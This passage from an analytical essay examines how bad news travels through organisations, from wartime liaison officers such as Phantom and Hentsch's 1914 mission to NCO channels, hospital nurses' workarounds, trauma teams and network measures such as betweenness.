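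The British Army built the most elaborate system for this, a regiment called Phantom, after the outbreak of the Second World War. Its patrols worked at division headquarters or with a forward unit, and sent what they learned by coded radio to army headquarters. Phantom detachments at the corps and at neighbouring divisions listened in, deciphered the messages and passed them to the commanders there. According to an after-action report on the American sector in Normandy, a message usually got through within half an hour of the event. When the Allies closed the Falaise pocket around a German army in August 1944, two corps commanders heard of it from Phantom before the commanders of their own leading divisions knew.

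The American general George Patton converted a cavalry group into a similar service for his Third Army. Its messages skipped corps headquarters, so army headquarters was consistently better informed than the corps below it. Phantom's design seems better in this respect, because an officer who hears the news at the same time as his superior has less reason to feel that someone has gone behind his back.

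Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery relied more on liaison officers than on radios. Each day six to eight of them, mostly majors, drove to different parts of the front and returned to report to him in person. He told one, a Canadian major called Dick Malone, to find out how far forward the patrols really were, how much ammunition the front line had and how many men it had lost, and to ask the commander there in person about his plan for the next day. Montgomery questioned the officers hard about what they had seen. Winston Churchill watched them report for nearly two hours and thought the system was an invaluable check on the reports from the various headquarters.

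Most of these officers had no ambition for a military career, which Griffin finds surprising. Their lack of ambition may have made them better observers, since they had no promotion to lose by bringing bad news. They also lived at Montgomery's command post and were fond of him. They presumably risked less by telling him that a division was doing badly than the division's own commander would have.

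### Why commanders resented the observers

Commanders tend to dislike visitors who report on them to their superiors. One senior American commander in Normandy greeted his Phantom officer with words close to "What the hell are you doing here?" Other officers called such visitors spies, and some of Patton's patrols had to overcome a comparison with the Gestapo. Under Montgomery, a major sometimes had to ask a general why his division was so slow.

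French commanders in the First World War had good reason to fear visiting observers. The army's commander, Joseph Joffre, sent captains and majors to inspect units and check that they were carrying out his instructions. Many commanders lost their posts after adverse reports from these officers. A general who knows this may well tidy up his headquarters before the visit and say as little as possible, so that the observer brings back the same softened account as the written report.

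Phantom and Third Army tried to reduce suspicion with rules. A Phantom officer had to report facts, not his own conclusions, and name his source, usually the commander or a staff officer of the unit he was with. Third Army's patrols could send nothing until the division's operations officer or another responsible staff member had approved it. Griffin reports that suspicion usually faded once staffs understood this, and that some divisions later asked for patrols to join them.

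Under these rules, however, an officer could report only facts that somebody on the staff had confirmed, so he could not easily say that the men seemed exhausted and the colonel had lost his grip. Napoleon sent his aides to get that kind of news. The approval rule also let the division soften bad news before sending it. Reports still skipped the levels above the division, which made the channel faster but probably not much franker.

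Visiting officers may learn more when local commanders know them. In the First World War, the German army assigned each of its visiting staff officers a particular section of the front. He went there every week with a questionnaire on morale, supplies and fortifications, and returned during battles to see for himself. The local commanders gradually stopped treating him as an outsider and told him more. This kind of trust takes time to build, so sending a stranger after something has gone wrong is unlikely to work as well.

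Griffin notes that some commanders took their observers' reports at face value and made decisions that led to defeat. An observer sees one place on one day, and if he is the commander's favourite, people may hesitate to contradict him. Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, praised the wartime information services but warned that careless use would damage relations between commanders at different levels. The army disbanded the liaison units soon after the war, mainly because it no longer wanted to pay for them.

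Griffin's evidence is too weak to support his view that the observers' value has been proven over thousands of years and that abuses were exceptional. The army office that requested the study had asked how units with such officers compared with units without them, but he had little time and chose his cases according to what sources the college held. He mostly describes successful commanders who used observers, plus a few unsuccessful ones who didn't. But Lee won some of his best-known battles without the staff corps he wanted. Germany lost the First World War despite having good observers, and Montgomery had his liaison officers when his attempt to seize the bridge at Arnhem failed in September 1944.

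The narrower claim, that the observers brought back information faster and in more detail than the routine reports, has much better support. The Falaise case shows this directly, since two corps commanders knew something their own divisions had not yet reported. It does not establish whether they decided anything differently as a result.

### General staff officers and Hentsch's mission to the Marne

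The Prussian and later German army had a channel that depended less on one commander's favourites. Its general staff was a body of selected, specially trained officers who served in headquarters throughout the army. In the wars of the late nineteenth century, its chief, Helmuth von Moltke, placed trusted members on the staff of each field army. They supplemented the official reports with private letters to him about bottlenecks and the mood of the troops, which the standard telegrams left out. Griffin calls the system imperfect but extremely consistent and reliable.

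The unofficial letters relied on an official relationship. A general staff officer worked for the commander of his army but also belonged to an organisation with its own chief and training, so he could often guess how a colleague in another headquarters would understand a short message. The arrangement also left it unclear how much authority an officer had when he brought instructions from the chief. In September 1914 this question became the subject of a famous First World War dispute.

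By then Moltke's nephew, Helmuth von Moltke, was chief of the general staff. His armies had advanced deep into France, and a gap had opened between the First and Second Armies on the right wing near the Marne. *The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 2024), a reprint of a 1922 article by a British brigadier general, describes how little the high command knew about this. Its headquarters in Luxembourg was more than 150 miles from the First Army, and wireless messages took eight to twelve hours to get through. By 8 September Moltke had no clear idea of what was happening.

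That day he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, the head of his intelligence section for foreign armies, by car on a round trip of some 400 miles to visit five armies. Hentsch visited three of them and spent the night at Second Army headquarters. Early the next morning, the Second Army's commander decided to withdraw behind the Marne. Hentsch agreed and drove on to the First Army, where he discussed the situation with its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl. On the afternoon of 9 September, Hentsch ordered the First Army to retreat as well, in the name of the high command.

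Hentsch, a lieutenant colonel, had ordered an army to retreat, and the German advance in France was over. He went on to serve in Romania, received a high decoration and died after a gallbladder operation in February 1918. After the war, a false rumour spread that a court martial had convicted him and had him shot.

The dispute is about what Moltke had told Hentsch. An official inquiry, which Hentsch had requested, found in May 1917 that Moltke had told him to bring back a clear picture of the situation and, if a withdrawal on the right wing had already begun, to direct it so as to close the gap between the two armies. Since the Second Army had already decided to withdraw, the inquiry concluded that Hentsch had kept within his instructions.

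Hentsch remembered having much broader authority. He wrote that he had full powers to issue orders, and that "in case of necessity" he was to order the whole army back to a line running through Reims and Soissons. According to the inquiry, he could give orders only after somebody else had begun the retreat, whereas by his own account he could decide for himself that it was necessary.

This will probably never be settled. According to the blog *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), Moltke never put the instructions on paper, and neither man made notes of their last conversation. The only document from the time is Hentsch's report, dated 15 September, six days after the retreat. Moltke had died by the time of the inquiry. The inquiry also found that the Second Army's commander had made his decision independently, although Hentsch had just spent the night at his headquarters. That may well be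 true, but it's hard to believe the two had not discussed retreating.

The officers of the First Army had good reason to accept an order from Hentsch. Edmonds explains that the army had for decades expected general staff liaison officers to explain the chief's orders and, if necessary, to give orders in his name. Kuhl had served on the general staff for 22 years, and Hentsch had once worked under him. Days earlier, Hentsch had brought the First Army an order to turn and face Paris, but had told Kuhl that there was no hurry. The army's commander, Alexander von Kluck, continued south instead and used what Hentsch had said to justify it.

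Hentsch's visits changed two of the high command's decisions, or at least how the First Army carried them out. On the first visit he made an order sound less urgent than it was on paper. On the second he brought news that the neighbouring army was about to withdraw, and an order that followed from it. He could look at the situation, argue with Kuhl and decide on the spot, which Moltke could not do from Luxembourg with messages that took half a day. Hentsch was hardly faster than the wireless, however, since he reached the First Army only on the second day of his trip.

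It is much less clear whether Hentsch caused the retreat itself. Once the Second Army withdrew, the gap beside the First Army would have widened further, and Kluck might have had to retreat anyway. The inquiry left later historians to decide whether the retreat was necessary. A century later, HistoryNet still lists among the war's unanswered questions what would have happened if the two commanders had refused to follow Hentsch's "recommendation". Calling it that, rather than an "order", already favours one side of the dispute. A written sentence from Moltke would have settled what Hentsch had the authority to order, but not whether he was right to order it.

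### The sergeants' channel

The US Army has a permanent second channel through its non-commissioned officers (NCOs), the sergeants and corporals who lead enlisted soldiers. According to the study guide *NCO Support Channel explained*, the army regarded this channel as informal until a regulation formalised it in December 1976. Sergeants had presumably been talking to each other about their units long before then.

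The February 2025 edition of that regulation, the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy*, described the NCO channel as one that "parallels and complements the chain of command". The channel runs from the command sergeant major, the senior NCO of a battalion or larger unit, to the first sergeant of each company, and then to the other NCOs and the soldiers. The latest edition (2026) took effect in April, and its summary of changes doesn't mention the channel.

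The regulation lists eleven things that the channel should help with, including training soldiers, running the unit from day to day, looking after equipment and caring for families. Carrying warnings upwards is not one of them. The closest provision makes NCOs advisers. A platoon sergeant advises the officer who leads the platoon, and a command sergeant major advises the commander on the training, performance and conduct of enlisted soldiers. As the regulation describes it, the channel mostly carries standards and instructions downwards, and its usefulness for passing bad news upwards depends on what the NCOs choose to tell their officers.

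In practice, senior NCOs may do much more. The Company Leader's *The Command Sergeant’s Major Role in Fires and Maneuver* (2019) describes command sergeants major who move freely around a brigade and pass information between companies, battalions and the brigade staff. They tell planners how soldiers see the situation and explain the planners' intentions to the soldiers. They act as informal coordinators, although they hold one of the most visible jobs in the unit. The chief petty officers on carriers were in much the same position.

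The arrangement has an advantage over the directed telescope. A sergeant major belongs to the unit, so his visit to a company is less likely to look like an inspection from above. He also has his own line to the first sergeant, who may tell him about a problem that the captain has not yet admitted to the battalion commander. But both lines end at the same commander. If he doesn't trust his sergeant major, or doesn't want to hear about the problem, the second line fails too. The Company Leader article makes the commander's trust a condition of the sergeant major's freedom to move around.

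Despite formal recognition, the channel is evidently still unreliable because it depends on the people in it getting along. In her foreword to Robinson's *Leveraging Command Sergeants Major and Operations Sergeants Major* (2026), Tammy Everette, the commandant of the Army's NCO academy, argued that the Army can no longer leave the partnership between officers and senior NCOs "to chance or personality". She urged sergeants major to step forward and commanders to make room for them, almost fifty years after the regulation recognised the channel.

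There is also little evidence of what the channel achieves. Meek's *Reinforcing the Foundation* (2026), an army publication, calls NCOs the "connective tissue" of the organisation, but this is an assertion rather than a finding. Everette relies on illustrative stories to argue that the combined leadership of officer and NCO makes the difference between a defence that holds and one that breaks. The idea is plausible, but separating the effect of a good partnership from that of two good leaders would require comparing otherwise similar units.

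### Planners who had studied together

Some officers have contacts outside the chain of command because they studied together. In 1983 the US Army opened the School of Advanced Military Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The school gave selected officers, mostly majors, an extra year of training in planning large campaigns. Other officers nicknamed its graduates "Jedi Knights". After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the region, asked for some of the graduates. That September, a group of four under Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Purvis began work in Saudi Arabia on a plan for a ground offensive.

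Their assignment was official, but they also had unofficial ties to fellow graduates who worked as planners in the army and corps headquarters below Schwarzkopf's. Planners with the same training could quickly understand a half-finished plan, and could ask each other what a draft meant without a formal request between two generals. This resembles the old Prussian system, except that the American graduates had no chief of their own to report to. Schwarzkopf at first allowed very few people to know about the offensive, which limited what the planners could share.

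The coalition won the ground war of February 1991 overwhelmingly, in about a hundred hours. The network deserves little of the credit, because the coalition had already bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks and had far better equipment. The planners' first proposal, an attack with a single army corps, also met strong criticism in Washington, and the final plan used two. The graduates' contacts probably saved time and prevented misunderstandings between headquarters, but the same officers would have exchanged drafts through normal staff channels anyway.

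*Leadership in Groups* (Stratton, 2006), a US Air Force thesis, studied how informal ties form by surveying 431 military students and instructors seven times in eight weeks. It tracked where formal and informal leaders stood in networks based on liking and on competence at the task. The results supported three of its six hypotheses. The surveys covered only those eight weeks, so they can't show whether former classmates still call each other years later when something goes wrong.

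### CompanyCommand

The least official of these channels, CompanyCommand, began as a website. Two young officers, Nate Allen and Tony Burgess, set it up with friends in 2000, on their own initiative and in their own time. Both had commanded companies, units of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers, and had found it useful to compare experiences. The site let other captains do the same with people they had never met. The army later adopted it and supported it from the military academy at West Point.

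A captain who commands a company is often the only company commander his soldiers see every day. The captains who could help him most are in other battalions or on another continent, and the chain of command connects him to them only through several levels of superiors. On the forum he could ask how others had trained for a particular task, or what they had said to a dead soldier's parents. A new captain could also admit there that he didn't know how to do something, which is harder to say to the colonel who writes his evaluation.

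Officers used CompanyCommand mostly to share experience and advice with others of the same rank, as chiefs on different carriers did with the sea stories. This makes it a poor substitute for a channel that carries warnings to senior officers. A hundred captains may agree on the forum that a vehicle is dangerous, but the general who could withdraw it won't know unless someone reports it to him.

The forum attracted many officers, which suggests that they found it useful, but its popularity does not show that their companies fought better or lost fewer soldiers. Captains who spend their evenings looking for advice are probably more conscientious than average, so their units might do better even if they learned nothing from the forum.

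When the army adopted the site, it provided money and better security, and the site no longer depended on its founders' free time. Adoption also gave captains reason to wonder who else was reading. The NCO channel had become official in a similar way in 1976, but sergeants could still talk in private whatever the regulation said. On a website run by the army, the army hosts the conversation itself, so an officer who would once have described his own mistake may describe someone else's instead.

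## What do middle managers do with safety information?

Most civilian organisations have no liaison officers or sergeants major. When a nurse or an engineer notices something wrong, the news usually has to pass through a middle manager. Researchers disagree about these managers. Those who study strategy mostly describe people who translate between levels and connect them, while those who study why employees keep quiet describe bosses who can't or won't act on what they hear. They disagree partly because the first group studied plans and new practices, which mostly travel down, and the second studied problems and complaints, which have to travel up.

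### Four roles in strategy

The best-known description of the connecting work comes from the management scholars Floyd and Wooldridge, who in 1992 reported on 259 middle managers in 25 organisations. They distinguished four roles by whether a manager influences people above or below, and whether the manager's ideas fit the existing strategy or depart from it. Their later book, *The Strategic Middle Manager*, devotes a chapter to each role. The last column of the table gives invented examples of what each role could mean for a safety problem.

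| Role | Direction | What the manager does | Invented safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championing alternatives | Up | Proposes initiatives that depart from current plans | Argues for postponing a launch |
| Synthesising information | Up | Interprets events for superiors | Explains that five minor faults have one cause |
| Facilitating adaptability | Down | Gives staff room to work differently | Lets a team try a slower procedure |
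| Implementing strategy | Down | Turns decisions into daily work | Builds a new safety check into the rota |

A warning depends mostly on the two upward roles. Synthesising is the more delicate, because a manager who condenses ten reports into one paragraph has to leave things out. Her summary may reveal a pattern that nobody below her could see, but it may also omit the detail that mattered most.

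Middle managers' influence on strategy seems to vary with the organisation. Those in firms that keep looking for new products and markets reported more upward influence, and more ideas that departed from the strategy, than those in firms that defend an established business. In *Middle Management's Strategic Influence and Organizational Performance* (1997), Floyd and Wooldridge found that managers reported more influence if their units worked across the organisation's boundaries. Firms also tended to perform better when their middle managers had similar levels of downward influence but different levels of upward influence. A few managers pushing new ideas may be enough for strategy, but safety is different because a fault may turn up in the unit of a manager who never pushes anything.

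These managers were describing their own influence and may have overrated it. Currie used the same four roles in a thesis on Britain's National Health Service. He found that middle managers mainly implemented changes, with only some examples of the other roles.

The Japanese management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka gave middle managers a larger role. In *Toward Middle-Up-Down Management* (1988), he argued that organisations have to create information as well as process it, and that "top-down" and "bottom-up" management both overlook this. In his model, top managers set out a vision, and middle managers invent the concrete concepts that close the gap between that vision and what exists. His example was Honda's development of a small car, the City.

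If Nonaka is right, middle managers are the people most likely to notice when a plan doesn't fit the facts, because they deal with both. But he also gave them the job of resolving the contradiction. A manager who has learned to treat every gap as a design problem may keep looking for a solution when she should be telling her superiors that there isn't one yet. On the night before the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol had no solution yet to the gap between the schedule and the booster seals.

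### Carrying new practices into health care

Birken, Lee and Weiner (2012) applied similar ideas to hospitals and clinics in *Uncovering middle managers' role in healthcare innovation implementation*. They proposed that middle managers help staff take up a new practice by spreading information about it, fitting that information to local conditions, turning the practice into daily tasks and persuading people that it is worthwhile.

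One example is an American programme to improve chronic disease care in health centres that serve poor communities. Middle managers told staff that the programme required booking follow-up appointments in advance. They then worked out that the front desk could book the next visit as each patient left, instead of waiting for the patient to call, and showed staff how to do this in the appointment system. They also argued that regular visits would prevent emergencies and give staff more control over their schedules.

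This theory came with examples but no new data to test it. *Elaborating on theory with middle managers’ experience implementing healthcare innovations in practice* (Birken, DiMartino and colleagues, 2016) later provided some evidence. At a nursing conference in Cleveland, 63 people who had overseen a new practice as middle managers rated all four roles above 6.6 on a seven-point scale of importance. When they had to rank the roles, 60 percent put persuasion last. They seem to have seen themselves more as sources of practical information than as advocates. But people who attend a conference on innovation probably favour it, and nobody checked whether the practices they oversaw had taken hold.

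Birken, Lee and Weiner thought that middle managers could also carry information from staff to the top, but most of their examples show information moving down to staff. In studies they reviewed from other industries, some middle managers withheld information about a new practice, spoke badly of it or were slow to act on it. To protect their own position, middle managers in one public organisation revolted against a change and stopped it.

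### People whose information others rely on

In many companies, someone other than the manager connects people. For *Information and Informality*, Larsson, Segerstéen and Svensson (2011) observed and shadowed managers at an international high-tech firm and conducted 14 interviews. They found that information spread largely through personal networks, and that colleagues treated certain people in these networks as leaders because those people had reliable knowledge of both the technology and the organisation.

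As well as passing on news, these informal leaders explained what it meant and what the company's priorities were, both in official meetings and in casual conversation. The formal leaders concentrated on saying what results they expected, giving feedback and organising projects.

Larsson told Social Science Space, in *Informal Leadership* (2011), that the researchers became curious about informal leaders only during the fieldwork, when they saw how much the firm relied on certain individuals. They found that informal leaders and managers shared the work fairly smoothly. They had assumed that informal leaders were doing what managers ought to do, and that the solution was to train the managers.

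This is close to a pure case of the informal coordinator, since the authority comes entirely from knowledge. The study drew on one firm and 14 interviews, so it can't show how common such people are. It also described everyday work, and an arrangement that works well for sharing technical advice may not work when the news would embarrass a manager.

Leino, Urrila and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Leadership in Organizations*, interviewed 22 senior people at technology organisations in 11 European countries, who thought that informal leaders helped both them and their organisations. The method may have encouraged favourable answers, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and further recommendations, and began by describing informal leadership as taking initiative and responsibility, which few managers would object to. Leino and colleagues also cite recent work by Qiu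 and others, who suggest that a supervisor may come to see a very competent informal leader as a rival and fear losing influence. This matters for safety because an engineer whom everybody consults will often hear about a unit's faults before its manager does, and a manager who sees her as a rival is unlikely to welcome her reports.

### Why employees don't tell their managers

Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, asked which managers make people keep quiet. They conducted 89 interviews with employees at several levels of a high-tech multinational, in two manufacturing and two research units that had scored differently on a company survey about speaking up. When people explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss.

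According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, people's reasons for holding back differed by level. With their immediate boss, they more often expected speaking up to be useless than dangerous, by about 1.8 to 1. Those who expected it to be useless thought the boss was too weak, or too constrained by the organisation, to do anything. With leaders further up, fear was the more common reason, and those who expected nothing to happen thought the leader could act but wasn't interested.

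A middle manager can be approachable and honest and still hear very little about safety problems, because her staff have concluded that telling her changes nothing. Training her to listen better wouldn't help much. She would need the power to fix problems herself, or a superior who reliably fixes them when she asks.

Senior leaders influenced people partly through the stories told about them and the policies they set. They also dealt with staff directly when gathering information or solving problems several levels down. Much of the fear staff felt toward them came from habitual deference to rank rather than anything the particular leader had done, so an approachable director starts at a disadvantage compared with an equally approachable supervisor.

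Detert and Treviño suspected that hotlines, ombudsmen and open-door policies can make employees feel less safe, because providing them implies that speaking up is risky. One employee asked who paid the ombudsman's salary. But companies may set up such schemes because employees are already afraid, and closing a hotline could leave them with nobody to tell. The interviews recorded beliefs at a single company and did not track actual warnings. Most research on higher-level leaders can't establish causes either, according to the review *Leadership in Layers*.

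Some companies try to get around the problem by having senior managers meet the staff of the managers below them. *Being Bypassed*, an exploratory study of these meetings from the viewpoint of the technology managers left out of them, describes the practice as widespread but inconsistent, with little scholarly research behind it. Managers might dislike these meetings for the same reason that some army commanders called visiting observers spies.

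Telling a colleague is easier than telling any of these people, but it may achieve less. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) examined how a unit's performance relates to where its employees take their concerns. According to an INSEAD Knowledge commentary, *Tell Your Boss About the Problem, if You Have One*, the research found that organisations do better when people take problems to the boss rather than to their peers. The causation could run the other way, since people are more willing to tell a boss who runs the unit well. Still, the finding is a real objection to the idea that informal talk makes up for weak formal channels. The captains' forum CompanyCommand had the same limitation.

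### Nurses' quick fixes

In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) describe hospital staff getting help from colleagues while the problem itself went unreported. Their study drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. The researchers chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is an unlikely explanation for the unreported problems.

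Researchers observing nurses counted 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Twenty-eight were errors, such as preparing a patient for a procedure she didn't need. The other 166 were what the researchers called problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing or something else got in the way. In 93 percent of the problems, the nurse found a way to continue the patient's care and did nothing further about the cause.

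One night, for example, a nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen. She took some from another ward, including several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds within minutes, but the other ward now had less linen, and whoever was responsible for supplying linen didn't know anything had gone wrong.

When nurses needed help, they tended to ask people they were close to rather than those who could correct the problem. They did this for 42 percent of the problems and did the opposite for 7 percent. Asking a friend protected a nurse's reputation for coping and spared her an unpleasant conversation with a doctor or manager. Because the informal network worked well for getting linen and medicines, the hospital didn't hear about the shortages.

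According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), Tucker found that the most experienced nurses were especially good at solving such problems but rarely went after the cause. An informal coordinator, such as a long-serving nurse who knows whom to ring on every ward, may therefore hide the supply system's failures better than anyone else, unless she also tells somebody who can change the system.

Only 7 percent of the nurses' responses counted as an attempt to prevent the problem from recurring, even though Tucker and Edmondson included anything that drew attention to it. In one such case, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left him there on his specialised bed, which her own unit needed back. When intensive care asked for the bed, the cancer nurse returned it and also phoned the intensive-care manager, saying first that she didn't want to get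 anyone in trouble and then explaining what had happened.

Even speaking up rarely changed anything. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which describes an earlier report on this research, mentions only one case in which the system was changed to stop a problem from recurring.

The sample was uneven, with a third of the hours coming from one small community hospital and just 90 minutes from another hospital. An observer who followed a nurse through her shift would also have missed anything she raised at a meeting the next week. But the gap between 93 and 7 percent is too large for these limitations to explain much of it, and the pattern held at all nine hospitals with only modest variation.

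### How leadership moves in a trauma team

The nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied had to choose between fixing a problem themselves and interrupting someone more senior. In some emergency teams, the senior person is already in the room. For *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), Klein, Ziegert and colleagues studied such teams at a trauma centre that Knowledge at Wharton identifies as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. The centre treats more than 7,000 badly injured patients a year. The researchers conducted 33 interviews and spent about 250 hours watching teams treat roughly 175 patients.

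A new team forms around each patient and usually lasts between 15 minutes and an hour. Some of its members may never have worked together. Three members can lead it: the attending surgeon, who is the most senior; the fellow, a qualified surgeon doing an extra year of training; and the admitting resident, who may have arrived only days earlier. Only one of them is supposed to direct the treatment at any moment.

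With a routine injury, the resident decides what to do first and gives the orders. The fellow stands close by and may ask what X-rays the resident wants, while the attending often leaves. If the patient gets worse, or the injury is one the resident hasn't seen before, the fellow or the attending comes to the bedside, asks questions and starts giving orders, and the resident steps aside. Once the senior doctor is satisfied that the others can manage, he steps back and they take over again.

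In one case, the attending surgeon sat with a soft drink about eight feet from a car-crash victim, writing notes while the fellow led. After the patient moaned a few times, the surgeon got up, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and procedures, and went back to his chair. Leadership had passed from the fellow to the surgeon and back within minutes.

Senior doctors may take over from juniors, but not the reverse. How often they do so depends on how urgent and unfamiliar the injury is, how much they like to be in control, how far they trust the junior, and whether they trust themselves to repair the junior's mistakes. In *Team leadership and coordination in trauma resuscitation*, Yun, Faraj and colleagues (2003) reached a similar conclusion after six months of observation. They judged firm direction more effective when the patient was severely injured or the team inexperienced, and a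 looser style better otherwise.

On aircraft carriers, when the workload rose, whoever had the skill made the decisions, even if that person was sometimes of lower rank. In the trauma unit, higher-ranking staff took over decisions when there was danger. The two patterns are compatible because the attending surgeon is the highest-ranking person in the room and usually also the most skilled.

This arrangement avoids much of the upward filtering found elsewhere, since the surgeon can see the patient for himself. It also helps when residents don't realise they are in trouble and so would never report it. If the surgeon isn't watching, the nurses provide a second safeguard. They rank below the residents but often know more, and one attending told Klein and colleagues that the nurses would tell a resident who was making mistakes to stop, or would fetch the attending. One fellow advised new residents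 that "your nurse is your best friend," and when residents complained every month that the nurses had too much power, the senior doctors sided with the nurses.

Klein and colleagues saw few conflicts or errors, but they didn't compare the unit with others, so its results might be due more to expert surgeons and detailed treatment protocols than to how leadership passed between people. A surgeon can also check on a resident by walking eight feet, while a company director can't sit in on every project.

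### When the same position helps or blocks

Workload affects whether middle managers hear about problems. Tucker and Edmondson found that managers were more likely to learn of problems when they were on the ward. But hospitals had given nurses more independence partly by taking managers out of the daily work, and had staffed the wards so tightly that nurses missed breaks just to keep up. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with failures, which left even less time to look into the causes.

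More reporting would create work for managers too. Nurses in the study met about 0.7 problems an hour. At that rate, a ward with five nurses on duty around the clock would have about 83 problems a day. If nurses drew attention to 7 percent of them, the manager would hear of six at most. If they reported all 83, she would soon stop reading. Many of the problems would have the same few causes, so the number should fall once those are fixed, but only if the manager has time in the first weeks to get that done.

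A manager also needs her staff to trust her enough to mention a problem and her superiors to take her seriously enough to act. The nurses in the trauma unit had little formal rank, but the surgeons came when they called. The managers whom Detert and Treviño's interviewees considered powerless lacked that kind of backing. The two relationships can also conflict, since a manager who reports each of her team's mistakes to the director may please him but find that the team stops telling her about them. The cancer nurse's apologetic phone call suggests how carefully people have to handle this even between wards.

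Finally, people notice what happened to the last person who brought bad news. Radiology Business' *Beyond the Blame Game* retells a story about Alan Mulally, who as chief executive of Ford asked his managers to colour-code their reports green, yellow or red. For several meetings every report was green. When one manager brought a yellow one, about a problem that could delay a launch, Mulally applauded, and the others became more open. This is a single anecdote, and as chief executive Mulally could protect the manager from everyone else in the room, whereas a middle manager can't promise that her own boss will welcome bad news.

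Most punishments are much milder than dismissal. Tucker and Edmondson found that 70 percent of the nurses they interviewed believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own. Asking for help could make a nurse look incompetent. One nurse said that her manager would answer a small problem with "Solve it yourself." Another said that nurses on her floor used to suggest changes but had given up because nobody seemed to listen.

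Tucker and Edmondson concluded that hospitals value the wrong behaviour. A hospital that wants to learn needs what they called a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supply department about it, but managers usually think the ideal employee handles everything without bothering them. If hospitals promote the nurses who never complain, the next generation of middle managers will largely be people used to keeping problems to themselves.

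## What do measured communication networks show in a crisis?

Most of what researchers know about carriers, liaison officers and trauma teams comes from watching people work or asking them about it afterwards. An observer on a ship can see that a chief petty officer talks to everybody, but not how many messages would fail to arrive without him. Network researchers try to work this out by recording who contacts whom and calculating how much the others depend on each person. They have seldom done this during a real emergency, so most of the evidence comes from a few datasets.

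### Surveys, transcripts and message logs

The simplest way to map a communication network is to ask people who they talk to, as Krackhardt and Hanson did with questionnaires. People answer honestly only if they trust that managers won't use the answers against them. Some also claim to talk to everyone in their department because they don't want to offend anybody. Krackhardt and Hanson therefore advise managers to discount any tie that only one of the two people reports.

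Counting only the ties that both people confirm can throw away useful information. At one bank branch, many tellers said they talked to their supervisor about work every day, but she reported talking to only half of them. The tellers resented that information went up to her and little came back. A map of only the confirmed ties would have left out the evidence of this problem.

People don't fill in questionnaires during an emergency, so researchers who study emergencies prefer radio transcripts or message logs. These record what people did and in what order, but only on one medium. A log of text messages leaves out conversations in the corridor, and it doesn't show whether the recipients believed what they read.

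Maps of communication that ignore the order of messages make an organisation look better connected than it was. *Calling The Dead* (Livas, Renshaw and Butts, 2023) gives the example of person A, who calls B and only afterwards hears from C. On a map of the whole morning, C seems able to reach B through A, but A's only call to B came before C's news.

### Betweenness and the E-I index

A person's *degree* is the number of people they are in contact with. Their *betweenness* measures how much other people's contact with each other depends on that person. For each pair of other people, it takes the share of the shortest routes a message could follow between the two that run through that person. Betweenness is the average of these shares across all pairs, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

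Suppose there are two teams of five, and everyone talks to all four of their teammates but to nobody in the other team. An eleventh person, Ana, talks to one member of each team. The other ten people form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Twenty of these are teammates, who can talk directly. The remaining 5 × 5 = 25 pairs have one person in each team, and every route between them runs through Ana. Her betweenness is therefore 25/45 ≈ 0.56, the highest in the network. A manager looking for the person with the most contacts would overlook her, because she has only two and everyone else has at least four.

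The two people Ana knows are almost as important. Each connects four teammates to the other six people, a total of 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Losing any one of these three people would separate the teams, although only Ana looks like a go-between.

Now suppose two other people, one from each team, become friends. Ana's total falls from 25 pairs to the equivalent of 4, because most messages now have another route at least as short as hers. Her betweenness drops to about 0.09, and no single departure can separate the teams any more.

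The *E-I index* compares a unit's external ties (E) with its internal ones (I):

(E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when all ties are inside the unit, to +1, when all are outside. Each team in the example began with ten internal ties and one to Ana, so its index was (1 − 10) / (1 + 10) ≈ −0.82. The new friendship removes most of the dependence on Ana but raises the index only to (2 − 10) / (2 + 10) ≈ −0.67. The index also depends on the size of the unit. If all eleven people talked to one another, each team would have 30 external and 10 internal ties, and its index would be +0.5, because there are more people outside the team than in it. An index of zero therefore does not mean that people have no preference for their own unit.

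Neither measure shows whether a broker passes information on. *Leadership in a Crisis* (Li et al., 2024) distinguishes leaders who bridge gaps in a company's communication network from leaders who create them. It argues that the first kind can build a more cohesive and efficient network in a crisis.

### Friendships across units

Krackhardt and Stern (1988) introduced the E-I index in *Informal Networks and Organizational Crises*. They argued that organisations cope better with a crisis if friendships run between units instead of staying inside them. People tend to befriend those they work beside, so an organisation left to itself ends up with many friendships within units and few between them. This does little harm when each unit can do its own job independently, but in a crisis, units have to ask for help from people they hardly know and may regard as rivals.

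Krackhardt and Stern tested one of the theory's four propositions in simulated organisations. They varied whether friends worked mostly in the same unit or in different ones, then imposed a crisis. Over six trials, the results significantly supported the proposition that organisations with friendships across units would do better.

This is the only main study here in which researchers decided who had which ties. In a real company, a unit with many friends outside it may also have a better manager or easier work, so it is hard to tell which of these helped in the crisis. Assigning people to units largely avoids that problem.

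But six trials are few. If each trial compared one organisation of each kind and the test only counted wins, the cross-unit organisation would have to win all six for the result to be convincing by the usual standard, because it would win at least five by luck about 11 percent of the time. A test that also considered the size of the differences could have reached that standard with fewer wins. Participants in a simulation also have no jobs to lose and no long history of conflict with other departments. A better result doesn't show whether friends in different units passed on more information or were just more willing to help each other.

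Krackhardt and Stern also concluded that the effective structure does not arise naturally and has to be designed. A company can't assign friendships, but it can decide where people work. *Organizational Crises*, a chapter in a later book by Kilduff and Krackhardt, points out that people who change departments connect units that may not have been linked before. Careers create these links haphazardly, but the US Navy did something similar more systematically when it moved chief petty officers from ship to ship.

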